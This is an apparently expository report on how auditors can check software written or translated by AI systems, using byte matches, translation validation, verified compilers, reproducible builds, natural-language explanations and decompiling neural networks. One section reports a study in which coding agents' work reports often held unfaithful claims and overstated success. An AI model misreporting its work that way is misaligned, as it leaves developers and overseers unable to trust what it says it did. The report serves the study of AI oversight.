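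Hu and colleagues tested SymDec on 120 functions, each compiled in eight ways, for 960 tasks. SymDec found a confirmed difference in 4.5% of the first translations to pass all ten tests. A fuzzer with a similar amount of time found one in 2.4%.

By the end of the repairs, 97.2% of the tasks had a translation that passed the tests. For 56.5%, SymDec also completed its comparison without finding a difference. In most of the remaining cases, it ran out of time or could explore only some of the paths. Even a completed comparison has limits, because SymDec checks only inputs up to a certain size and uses simplified models of the outside functions a program calls. It also requires the number and types of the function's inputs, which decompilers often get wrong.

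### What a byte match proves

Game hobbyists aim for a translation that compiles to a byte-for-byte match with the original program. When a function matches, its behaviour needs no further tests. The auditor doesn't have to trust the person or model that wrote the translation, and anyone with the right compiler can repeat the check in seconds.

A byte mismatch is weak evidence that a readable version is wrong. In *Decaf*, Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026) improved Ghidra's output with a tool that adds missing declarations, then tested the improved output on optimised functions from ExeBench. It passed all its tests for 80.3% of the functions but matched the original bytes for only 40.8%. For functions compiled without optimisation, the figures were 83.1% and 17.2%. Most of the translations that failed to match therefore still passed their tests.

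Compiled code that nearly matches the original program is weak evidence that the readable version is correct. Shypula and colleagues discuss a function that splits a number into two factors, for example to find an image's width and height from its number of pixels. For 10, it returns 5 and 2. Their model wrote one correct version and another that stops too early and returns 4 and 2. When compiled, both versions would need the same number of byte changes to match the original.

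Byte matching is more useful when a system can make many attempts. Decaf has a language model write 32 versions of each function, compiles them all and picks any exact match. This raised the share of optimised functions with a match from 38.0% to 70.9%. When no version matches, a second model compares the assembly and picks the version most likely to behave like the original. With this method, 83.9% of the chosen versions passed their tests, compared with 59.1% when the first model wrote only one version.

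Long functions are harder to match than short ones. tangOS decomps, a group that rebuilds games, has matched about 98% of the functions in Super Mario 64 DS but only about 91% of the code, so the unmatched functions are several times longer than average. An auditor can't assume the unmatched part of a program is unimportant just because it contains few functions.

Byte matching requires the original compiler. Shypula and colleagues assume the auditor has it, and point out that software can often identify the compiler from the binary.

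Even an exact match can mislead a reader. Suppose a translator adds a safety check to a function that returns the next whole number:

```c
long next(long x) {
    if (x + 1 < x) return -1;    /* the sum is too large */
    return x + 1;
}
```

The first line appears to check whether `x` is already the largest number a `long` can hold, but gcc deletes this check under its usual optimisations because C lets compilers assume that signed addition never overflows. The function therefore compiles to the same bytes as one without the check. The source matches the program exactly, but a reader would still believe that the program checks for overflow.

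A byte match shows only that a particular compiler turns this text into this program. To learn what the program does by reading the text, the auditor also has to know how that compiler interprets it.

### Proving that C and machine code agree

Translation validation is a way to prove that a particular piece of machine code correctly implements its source code. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small central part of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Researchers had already proved that seL4's C source code meets its specification, but that proof didn't cover compilation, where gcc could still have introduced an error.

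Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), extended the proof to the binary. Their version of seL4 has about 9,500 lines of C, which gcc compiled to 11,736 ARM instructions. The method has three main steps:

1. A tool breaks the C down into simple operations, with arrows showing which operation can follow which. A field of a record becomes a distance from an address, as it is in the binary.
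2. Another tool converts the machine code into the same form. It relies on a detailed mathematical description of ARM processors, and it proves that each conversion agrees with that description.
3. For each function, solvers search for an input on which the C and the machine code give different results. If they establish that no such input exists, the two agree.

For the nine bytes that multiply by 12, the solver would have to find a 64-bit number x for which 4 × (x + 2x) differs from 12 × x. No such number exists, so the proof is complete.

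Loops need an extra step, because a solver cannot go through every possible number of repetitions. The function that adds up a list, from the section on decompilers, shows how this works. One version steps through the list with a counter `i`, while the machine code moves an address forward and counts down. At the start of every pass through the loop, they should correspond like this:

| | C version | Machine code |
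|---|---|---|
| Total so far | `total` | `%rax` |
| Next entry | `values[i]` | the entry at the address in `%rdi` |
| Entries left | `count - i` | `%rsi` |

The solver first checks that the table is true before the first pass, when both totals are 0 and the whole list remains. It then assumes the table is true at the start of some pass and checks that it will still be true at the start of the next. It will be, because both versions add the same entry, move on by one entry and have one fewer left. The table is therefore true for lists of any length. Both versions stop when no entries are left, so they return the same total.

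With gcc's first level of optimisation, Sewell and colleagues proved 234 of the 260 functions correct. The solvers took 59 minutes, and converting the machine code took another six to eight hours. The tool did not attempt the other 26, mostly because they control hardware directly, which the original proof about the C code didn't cover either. At the second level, which makes seL4 faster, the tool proved 145 of 225 functions correct. It tried and failed to prove 18 others, usually because the compiler had rearranged a loop so much that the tool couldn't find matching points in the two versions.

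They found no real compiler errors, but they did find small differences between gcc's interpretation of C and the one used in the earlier proof. One involved the rules about when two pointers may refer to the same memory, which is another case where a compiler may assume something a reader doesn't expect.

The result no longer depends on gcc or on the tool that reads the C. It still depends on the description of the ARM processor, the solvers and other proof software, and the assumption that the computer loads the binary into memory correctly.

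Such tools also need upkeep. *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* (Spinale, 2025) describes a project to rebuild the software for newer versions of seL4 and gcc. In September 2025, the part that checks proofs was complete, but the part that searches for them was still in development.

The method uses no hints from the compiler, so in principle it doesn't matter whether the C was written before or after the machine code. An auditor could have a language model translate the binary into C, then try to prove that the two match. This would catch a mistranslated loop or a safety check that isn't in the binary, but not a misleading name.

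### Proofs written by AI agents

Most software isn't important enough for experts to spend months proving that its binary is correct, but AI agents can now do much of this work. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) had agents write such proofs for smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on the Ethereum blockchain.

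Ethereum runs these contracts as bytecode, a kind of machine code for an imaginary processor. For each contract, an agent writes a readable version in a language called Stele, which resembles the usual source language but spells out details such as what happens when a number gets too large. The agent then proves that whenever the bytecode finishes running, it returns the same result and leaves the same balances and other stored data as a run of the Stele version. A program called Lean checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the agent. A mistake in the readable version can make the proof fail but can't lead to a proof of something false.

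Agents completed proofs for all 35 contracts in the study, some close to Ethereum's size limit of 24 kilobytes. For nine contracts that the researchers followed in detail, writing the readable version took one to five hours, and proving that it matched the program took six to 35 hours. Four of the nine needed no human help after the initial instructions. After one contract's source code changed, an agent repaired the proof in under two hours, compared with 18 hours for the original.

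These proofs come close to what a strict rule on translation would require, which is a readable text and a guarantee that it describes the program that runs. The guarantee doesn't cover the fees for running a contract or the event records that contracts publish, because Stele leaves them out. The agents also started from source code in almost every case, which makes the readable version much easier to write than it would be from bytecode alone.

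Smart contracts are also unusually suitable for this kind of check because they are small, they run on a processor with a precise mathematical description, and their bytecode never changes once it is on the blockchain. A word processor is thousands of times larger and depends on an operating system that nobody has described in such detail.

One way to handle larger programs is to prove them correct in small pieces. *No More Translation at Runtime* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that converts programs from Intel-type to ARM processors. The system cuts the assembly into snippets that contain no branches and change each register at most once. A language model translates each snippet, and a solver checks whether the old and new versions always give the same results. If they don't, the model gets an explanation and can try again, up to five rounds.

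The proofs cover only the snippets. Combining the snippets into a whole program requires further assumptions, for example that no snippet depends on another in a hidden way and that the program passes data to outside libraries correctly. The translations are also as hard to read as the original, since each follows it a few instructions at a time. A readable translation combines many instructions into one expression or loop, which makes it harder to check.

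### Verified compilers

A verified compiler removes the need to prove separately for each program that the binary matches the source. The best known is CompCert, which compiles C. Its developers proved once that the machine code it produces behaves as the C source specifies, and the proof applies to every program it compiles. Anything proved about the C code is then true of the binary as well. *Sound Transpilation from Binary to Machine-Independent Code* (2018) gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used security library. Researchers proved that its code for authenticating messages was correct, and CompCert's proof extended that result to the binary.

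Tests support the claim. In a study cited by Sewell and colleagues, Yang and colleagues reported 325 previously unknown errors in 11 C compilers. All five errors they found in CompCert were in the part that first reads the source code, which the proof did not cover. They found errors in machine-code generation in every compiler except CompCert.

The seL4 researchers tried the CompCert compiler before they turned to translation validation. CompCert's proof and the seL4 proof use different mathematical descriptions of C, which might be inconsistent where an operating system deliberately breaks the rules of the language. Spinale adds that CompCert produces slower programs than gcc.

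A verified compiler helps only if the program starts as source code and its author uses that compiler. It also preserves only what the source code describes. For example, the time a program takes to look something up in memory can reveal a secret key to an attacker. That time depends on the exact sequence of memory accesses in the binary, which the C source code doesn't specify.

### Keeping the source code

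An AI system that writes source code can give an auditor that code as the readable version of its program. The auditor then has to know that the program in use came from that source and not from another version.

Reproducible builds solve this problem. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source code, tools and settings gets exactly the same bytes. Many builds fail this test for trivial reasons, such as a tool writing the current date or a folder name into the program. Debian and other Linux distributions have worked for years to remove such differences. When a build is reproducible, several independent groups can compile the source and check that they get the program that users have.

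This is the same byte comparison that the game hobbyists make, but without the search for a matching text, so it takes far less work than decompilation. It fails if an AI system changes the machine code after compiling, as SuperCoder does to make programs faster. In that case, the system could supply the ordinary compiled program and a proof that the changed parts behave the same way. It could also supply its changes as a file for the auditor to apply after compiling, which would reproduce the bytes but leave those parts unreadable.

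Reproducing the bytes doesn't rule out a compromised compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained the problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. An attacker could alter a compiler so that it secretly adds a way in whenever it compiles a login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice the alteration. But compilers are usually written in the language they compile, so an older version compiles each new one. The attacker could make the altered compiler add the alteration again whenever it compiles its own source code. The attacker could then restore the clean source code, and every new version the altered compiler built from it would still have the hidden behaviour.

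In that situation, both the login program and the compiler have clean source code, and their builds are reproducible because everyone who uses the altered compiler gets the same altered bytes. Thompson concluded that reading a program's source code is not enough to fully trust it, since people also depend on the tools that built it.

David A. Wheeler developed a check for this attack, called diverse double-compiling, which he published in 2005 and extended in a 2009 dissertation. It uses a second compiler from an independent source and works as follows:

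1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result has different bytes from the suspect compiler, because the two generate code differently, but it should behave as the source code says.
2. Use this result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the new bytes with the suspect compiler. If the suspect compiler is honest and was built from this source code by an identical copy of itself, they will be exactly the same.

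The comparison works because a compiler's output should depend on its source code and not on which compiler built it. A hidden alteration in the suspect compiler would be missing from the new bytes. The second compiler can be slow or even flawed, as long as it compiles this source code correctly and doesn't contain the same hidden alteration.

A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to read that source code. The check also depends on the two compilers being independent. If the same AI system wrote both, or could have altered both, an auditor would have less reason to rule out a hidden alteration shared by both.

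## Explaining code in ordinary language

A byte match or a proof can show that a readable text corresponds to the running program, but somebody still has to understand the text. Large programs contain more code than one person can read, and many people who have to approve software can't read code. An explanation in ordinary language can be much shorter than the code, and it can include the program's purpose, which the code often doesn't contain. However, the explanation is harder to check because a compiler can't detect false statements in it.

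### An obscure sorting function

The simplest way to get an explanation is to paste the code into a language model and ask for one. Huntley (2026), in *software doesn't need to be readable anymore. it needs to be explainable*, gives an example of how well this can work. He deliberately obscured a short function in Haskell, a programming language with a reputation for being hard to learn. The function, `f`, relies on three smaller ones:

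- `h` reverses a string. Its main line, `h (x:xs) = h xs ++ [x]`, reverses everything after the first character and then puts that character at the end.
- `p` goes through the string once from left to right. Whenever it finds a larger character in front of a smaller one, it swaps them. It also reports whether the string was already in order.
- `g` repeats `p` until a pass makes no swaps.

`f` applies `h`, then `g`. The suggested prompt is to have a model explain the function as if to a child, with a Python version for reference. According to the model's answer, the function "turns a string into its letters in alphabetical order". It flips the string backwards, then moves letters into order until nothing changes.

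Somebody who has never seen Haskell learns within seconds what the function is for. But the first step is useless, as a trial with the word "cat" suggests:

| | With the reversal | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first pass | tac | cat |
| After the first pass | act | act |
| After the second pass | act (no swaps) | act (no swaps) |

The same is true of every string. `g` stops only when no character is larger than the one after it, and a given set of characters has only one such arrangement, so the starting order can't affect the result. It can affect the speed. A string already in order, such as "act", needs only one pass, but reversing it first gives "tca", which needs three.

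The model's explanation includes the reversal but omits that it changes nothing. Both steps do happen, but a reader would naturally assume that the sorting depends on both. In a real program, an auditor would want to know about a step with no effect, because it might be a mistake or left over from an earlier version.

The phrase "alphabetical order" is also slightly wrong. Haskell compares characters by their numeric codes, which put all English capitals before the small letters, so "aB" becomes "Ba". The Python version has a subtler error in its function for a single pass, where a variable named `moved` is true when nothing has moved. The program still works because another function uses the same value under the name `done`, so no test would reveal the wrong name.

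### From single functions to whole programs

A program with thousands of functions needs several levels of explanation. A model can describe each function, summarize each file from those descriptions, and then describe the whole program from the file summaries, losing some detail at each level.

*Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) measures this loss with a fixed list of questions about what the code does. A document's score is the share of questions on which it agrees with the code. For a private system of 352 programs in COBOL, an old language still common in business, the documents scored 0.857 on 23,526 questions. After one more step of abstraction, the score fell to 0.426. The later version mostly omitted behaviour that the earlier one had described, rather than misdescribing it.

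Documents written by people normally omit things too. The official command documentation of Redis, a widely used database, contradicted the code on only 13 of 600 questions but left 242 unanswered. Some of those gaps were intentional because the documentation is for users. An overview doesn't have to cover everything, but an auditor can't conclude that a program never sends data over the network just because the overview doesn't mention it.

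The same questions can show where a document needs more detail. Revising the document for a demonstration COBOL system raised its score from 0.59 to 0.89.

Less is lost when coding agents describe their own changes. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. A pull request is a set of changes submitted for review, and it may contain several commits, or saved steps. The agents' messages for single commits matched the code slightly better than people's did (similarity scores of 0.72 versus 0.68), but their summaries of whole pull requests matched the commits slightly worse (0.86 versus 0.88).

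### Recording reasons while the code is written

A model that explains finished code can only infer why somebody wrote it that way. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) show how this can go wrong, using a small program they wrote to decide whether to grant access. The intended policy was to follow the highest-priority rule and, if two rules had equal priority, to let a refusal override a permission. The code instead followed the first matching rule in the list.

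OpenWiki, a tool that generates documentation from code, correctly described what the code did, but readers could not have learned from its description that the code departed from the intended policy. A small language model then had to add a function that followed that policy. It failed in all four attempts with OpenWiki's documentation and succeeded in all four with a description that stated the policy.

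An AI system could avoid this problem by recording its reasons as it writes. At least three research systems do this in different ways.

*TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) saves the history of each repair. One model call writes a program and another writes tests for it. When a test fails, the model repairs the code, and TraceCoder stores the test, the round of repairs, the failure message and the model's explanation of the cause with every snippet that changed. In one example, a program converts numbers to Roman numerals using a table that has no entry for 4. It returns IIII where the correct answer is IV, so TraceCoder stores that failure with the repaired table as the reason for the change.

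The failure message comes straight from the test run, so the model can't alter it, but the explanation is the model's own account and may be wrong. The Roman numeral example, which is only an illustration, contains such a mistake. A comment in the code wrongly says that the condition `n >= val` in the main loop should be `n > 0`. The original loop correctly converts 3999 to MMMCMXCIX, while the suggested change would produce MMMM.

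In a trial of TraceCoder on 30 small programming tasks, only 30% of the snippets had a repair record. With a different model, on 20 tasks, the share was 21%. The other snippets were unchanged from the model's first version, so there was no explanation of a repair for TraceCoder to store. Some of the tests also expected wrong answers.

*AuditCoder* (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026) starts its records earlier, with the plan. Before writing any code, a model divides the task into subproblems and gives each one an identifier, a goal and a contract that specifies its inputs and results. Every piece of code belongs to exactly one subproblem, and all later checks and repairs carry that subproblem's identifier. In the paper's example, a program must work out which days a seven-day travel pass covers. A check finds that the code drops the first day too early, and the record links this fault to the subproblem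 responsible. The repair then changes only the code for that subproblem.

On 200 programming tasks, an average of 97.25% of the final records had something in every required field, though a record with a false entry would still count. In a second experiment, which is more informative about accuracy, Huang and colleagues planted one fault in each of 100 programs. AuditCoder selected a part to repair in 93 of them, and the selected part contained the fault in 88 of those. Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the records help human reviewers.

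*NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps several versions of the same plan for different readers. NormCode is a language for tasks that AI systems carry out in steps, rather than for ordinary programs. The plan's author writes a draft in nearly natural language, and a compiler turns it into a formal version with numbered steps. The compiler also writes an English version, so that someone who knows the subject but not the notation can review the plan before it runs. Each step receives only the inputs the plan lists for it, and the system saves every intermediate result.

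The three kinds of record answer different questions:

| Record | Can answer | Cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| TraceCoder | Which failed test led to this line? | Was the test right, and why did the model write the lines it never repaired? |
| AuditCoder | Which part of the plan does this code serve, and how has it changed? | Was the plan right? |
| NormCode | What did this step receive, and what did it produce? | Why did a language model give that answer in this step? |

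### Rebuilding the code from its explanation

One way to test an explanation is to give it to a model that has never seen the code and ask the model to write the program from it. If the new program passes the original's tests, the explanation contained enough detail to reproduce the behaviour that the tests cover.

Arman and Molybog had one run of Gemini 3.5 Flash describe each of 11 files from SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, in ordinary language. A separate run then rewrote each file from its description and a list of the names that other files use. On average, the new files passed 32% of the original tests. One file passed every test in all three attempts, and four passed none in any attempt.

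The descriptions often left out small but necessary details, such as the exact wording of a message or a rule that a value must never change. When a file scored zero, it was usually because a syntax error or failed import stopped every test from running. A zero therefore doesn't mean the description would be useless to a person.

Descriptions that were longer relative to the code gave much better results. The file that passed everything was only 48 lines long, and its description used 57% more tokens than the code. An explanation that long is no quicker to read than the program, though it may still help somebody who can't read code.

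Better instructions can also help. Arman and Molybog had another model improve the prompt for writing descriptions, using the test results as feedback. The new prompt includes instructions to state exact constants, inputs and error conditions. On two files not used to improve the prompt, the average score rose from 0.5 to 1.0, and the descriptions were shorter.

They then tested the descriptions on real repair tasks. When an agent could not see the source file, it passed 8% of the tests with only a report of the problem, 21% with an ordinary description and 71% with an improved one. When the agent could read the source file, descriptions made no significant difference. It solved 33 of 58 tasks without a description and 29 with a short one.

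Rebuilding code from an explanation can't show that the explanation gives the wrong purpose. If the function that converts years to months were described as calculating weekly pay at 12 dollars an hour, a programmer would still rebuild it correctly, because both multiply by 12. Rebuilding does sometimes expose vague wording. Given the explanation of the Haskell function, one programmer might sort by numeric codes and match the original, while another might ignore case and fail on "aB".

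Another option is to write part of the explanation in a form that software can check. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) explains bugs with executable symbolic conditions, each of which can describe a large or even infinite number of faulty runs. A tool can then test whether the explanation is true. This works for claims about behaviour, but not for the reasons behind it.

### Changing the code and seeing whether the explanation changes

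An explanation that depends on the code should change when the code's behaviour changes. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*. They asked a model to explain a program, made one small change to the program, and asked again in a fresh session. A person then compared the two explanations and tried to identify the change.

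In one program, a function returns the smallest item in a list that always keeps its smallest item first. The researchers changed `self.heap[0]` to `self.heap[-1]`, so that the function returned the last item instead of the first. GPT-4 still described the function as returning the smallest item, apparently because it recognised a familiar kind of function and described how such functions normally work.

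The first experiment used 12 programs with 324 changes. Evaluators could identify the change from GPT-4's explanations in 76.5% of cases for single functions, but in only 17.3% for the most complex programs, which do several things at once. Some explanations were wrong. Others were too general to include the part that had changed, which is less serious because a short explanation can't include every detail.

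Khatib and colleagues then made 150 changes to 50 programs that people had written, most of them single functions. The success rate was 49.3% with GPT-4 and 85.3% with GPT-5.2. In nearly half of its successful cases, GPT-5.2 also described the change as a bug or predicted a crash. Nobody has repeated the study's test on complex programs with GPT-5.2 or the stronger models released since. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.2 may have detected departures from well-known algorithms. A model would have no well-known version to compare with a company's own pay rules or a method that an AI system had just invented.

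Misleading text inside a program can also affect explanations. One of the 12 programs printed each customer's name and wallet balance. After the change, it printed the contents of the shopping cart instead but kept the label "Wallet: ". GPT-4 still described the output as wallet balances.

In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested false names more systematically. They replaced the names in a piece of code with names from an unrelated piece and changed nothing else. A model then had to choose between a description of the actual code and a description of the code the names came from. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

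| Model | Original names | Placeholders such as `var0` | Names from other code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| LLaMA 3, 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |

For three of the four models, placeholders did almost no harm, while false names led to the wrong description about a quarter of the time. All four models are old, and current ones may be harder to mislead. In a separate test, three old models had to identify a variable's type, which was clear from the surrounding code, and a false name made little difference.

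These results matter when one model translates a program and another explains the translation. If the translator invents a wrong name, the explainer may base its whole explanation on that name. Someone could reduce this risk by replacing the invented names with placeholders, asking for a second explanation, and comparing it with the first.

### Coding agents' reports of their own work

After changing a program, an agent usually reports what it did, and many developers read this report instead of the code. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 such reports from real conversations between developers and agents against records of what the agents had done. They found that 162 reports (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it was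 false or went further than the evidence, so some of the unfaithful claims may have been true.

They also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. But it had uploaded the changes to the wrong place, so the pull request that the user wanted to update had not changed. Because these cases all began with an objection, they may overrepresent mistakes that users easily notice.

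Two other studies seem to show much better results. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found a poor match between description and code in only 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests, although the rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) used two language models to compare descriptions with code changes and found slightly higher average similarity for agents than for people.

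The difference probably comes from what the studies measured. Both of these studies used similarity scores, which show whether a description is about the same things as the code. If an agent changes a login function and wrongly reports that the login now works, the report could still score well because it is about the login function. Yang and colleagues checked whether each claim was supported, which is closer to what an auditor needs.

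### Asking another model to check

A second model can check an agent's report against the records of its actions, but the results depend on the instructions. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and records and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60% of those the researchers had identified. Their own detector used the same model but had it check each claim in turn for the known types of error. It found 87% and raised fewer false alarms. Both methods need a full record of the agent's actions, which an auditor may not have unless a rule requires the developer to keep it.

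There is little evidence that it is safer to choose a checker from a different company than the model that wrote the code, although two versions of the same model may share blind spots. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude reviewed code by a model of its own family and found all five planted bugs when they were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years. When recognising the bug required knowledge of a particular business, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. The range was just as wide with four models from three families. Each experiment used only five functions, but the results suggest that any reviewer may miss a fault if nobody has told it what the code should do.

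Asking a model to explain its verdict can also change the verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models rejected more correct programs when they also had to give an explanation and a correction, and that some of their reasons were persuasive but false. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated an experiment of this kind with six models and found a smaller effect, with the rate of false rejections rising by 5.4 percentage points. Farrag also found that the released code for checking one benchmark never ran the benchmark's tests, and corrected for such problems before comparing the prompts.

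When the models correctly rejected a faulty program, 99.5% of their explanations identified the planted fault, as judged by other models, and 93.1% of their proposed corrections passed the tests. But some of their corrections to programs that were already right introduced errors. An explanation of a fault is therefore more useful if it comes with an input the reader can use to make the program fail.

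### What explanations do for human reviewers

The most detailed evidence about readers comes from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), a controlled experiment with 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professionals. Each participant saw ten functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether the result is right. The participants had to decide whether each assertion was correct. Some also saw a comment explaining the assertion, and the comments varied in quality.

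One function returns the items that two lists have in common, in order and without duplicates. The faulty assertion for this function seems to account for duplicates, but it counts them in the wrong list. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns a single 1, while the assertion requires two. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, whereas 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function recognised that it was right.

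Across all the functions, participants correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the faulty ones. Their confidence was about the same for both kinds, roughly 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, and was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong. Participants who caught a faulty assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted it took 97.

The comments did not improve accuracy overall, even when they described the assertion exactly. Incomplete comments, which left out one of the assertion's conditions, had different effects on accuracy, confidence and speed:

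| | No comment | Incomplete comment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 62.7% | 54.3% |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.99 | 4.25 |
| Time per function | 94 seconds | 112 seconds |

The rise in confidence from incomplete comments is statistically significant. The fall in accuracy is significant compared with exact comments, but Kaufman and colleagues treat the difference from no comment as anecdotal. People took longest with exact comments, at 115 seconds. The explanations therefore slowed people down without helping them find errors.

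The experiment tested short assertions and comments from older models, and participants could assume that the function was correct. Explanations of whole programs might help more, since knowing where to look is more useful there. In the study of reverse engineers described earlier, for example, novices understood programs about twice as fast with a language model's help.

People overestimate how well they understand code, even when they haven't been given an explanation of it. *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2026) uses data from an earlier experiment in which students and developers read short pieces of Java. The readers believed they had understood the code in 69% of 440 cases, but they answered at least two of three questions about it correctly in only 49%. In 20% of cases, they believed they had understood the code but answered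 fewer than two questions correctly. So if a reviewer says an explanation was clear, that is weak evidence that they understood the program.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers trusted an AI code reviewer more when it explained more, but they followed its recommendation most often when the explanations were of moderate length. The researchers did not test whether explanations help people notice wrong recommendations, which they say would require a larger experiment that varies both the explanation and whether the recommendation is right.

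*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked engineers' eye movements and found that they looked longer at code labeled as written by a language model but did not review it more thoroughly. In the survey *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of respondents said they read every line of AI-written code before running it. Those who read more carefully reported fewer cases of accepted code turning out to be faulty, but these answers depend on memory and can't prove that careful reading caused the difference.

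People who can't program depend most on explanations, because they can't check them against the code. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) tested explanations of data analysis on business users who were warned not to trust the AI and paid to find flaws. The researchers suggest that other representations may allow more reliable judgements than ordinary language. They cite earlier work that found benefits from visual editors and from spreadsheets that show the intermediate results of each step.

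Kaufman and colleagues interviewed ten more programmers, who did best when they could compare an assertion with the function one part at a time. This suggests that explanations would be easier to check if they made short, separate claims, each next to the lines of code it describes. Programmers who suspected an error often confirmed it by working through an example that failed. The programmers were wrong in seven of the 12 cases where they relied partly on intuition.

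## Recovering programs from neural network weights

An AI system can also do a job without writing any code. A company that wants to sort customer complaints by urgency could have a language model write a program to do it, or have the model read each complaint and decide how urgent it is. In the second case, the procedure exists only in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve a neural network's answers.

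It is easy to print those numbers as C. A neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, so the first lines might look like this, with invented numbers:

```c
h1 = max(0, 0.83 * x1 - 1.27 * x2 + 0.05);
h2 = max(0, 0.12 * x1 + 0.94 * x2 - 0.31);
```

If all the other lines were added, this code would give the same answers as the network, but it wouldn't show what `h1` stands for. A decompiler for ordinary binaries has an easier task because it looks for loops and functions that a programmer wrote. A trained network never had source code, so a translator first has to find out whether the weights contain an orderly procedure.

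Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover programs from neural network weights. One of its founding papers, by Elhage and colleagues, compares this work to how programmers "reverse engineer complicated binaries into human-readable source code" (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*).

### From a small network to Python

The most literal form of translation turns a network into an ordinary program. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, did this automatically for recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and keep a short list of numbers, the hidden state, as their memory. Their method has four steps:

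1. Training. The method searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly.
2. Simplification. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same answers, so the method converts the network to a tidier equivalent. It also rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Finding bits or whole numbers. The method records the hidden state on many inputs. When the task was to add two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, which is what two bits would produce. On other tasks, the states form a grid. If they are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, each is 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
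4. Fitting formulas. A table now lists the next state for every combination of state and input. The method looks for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table and puts them into a Python loop.

Written a little more compactly, the program it recovered for binary addition is:

```python
def f(s, t):
    ys = []
    b = 0
    for c, d in zip(s, t):
        ys.append(b ^ c ^ d)
        b = b + c + d > 1
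    return ys
```

The program adds the two numbers column by column from right to left, as people do on paper. In each column, it writes 1 if an odd number of the three bits `b`, `c` and `d` are 1. It then sets `b` to true, which Python counts as 1, if at least two of the bits are 1. To add 3 and 1 (binary 011 and 001), it writes 0 and carries 1 in each of the first two columns, then writes 1 in the third, which gives 100, or 4. The variable `b` is the carry, but the reader has to recognise that because the network had no variable names to recover. Michaud and colleagues also used a proof tool to show that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, not just those in the tests.

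The method recovered a program that passed every test for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write programs from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 tasks but failed 13 of the 32 that the method solved. The researchers had already dropped every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the method failed on almost half of the tasks that the networks had fully learned. Some failures came from noise in the hidden states. Others, such as the failure on the task of finding the most frequent number in a list, occurred because the network stored information on a continuous scale rather than as whole numbers.

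The simplification step makes the recovered program much easier to read. For a network that adds up the last five numbers it has read, the method produced a correct program with or without this step. Without it, the program had starting values such as 198 and 483 and lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With it, the program stores the last five numbers and returns `a+b+c+d+e`.

### Decompiling transformers

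Current language models are transformers, a different kind of network that processes text in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring each token information from other tokens, and a further step then processes each token separately.

RASP is a small programming language, introduced in 2021, whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. `select` determines which positions each position draws information from, `aggregate` collects that information, and an elementwise operation does a calculation at each position. Researchers can compile a RASP program into a transformer, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does, which gives them test networks whose source program is known.

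Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, went in the other direction, starting from transformers that had learned their tasks by ordinary training. One of these had learned to copy a string of tokens. The recovered program uses `select` and `aggregate` twice:

1. At each position, record the token just before it.
2. To choose the next token, find the position whose recorded token is the same as the one just written, and write the token at that position.

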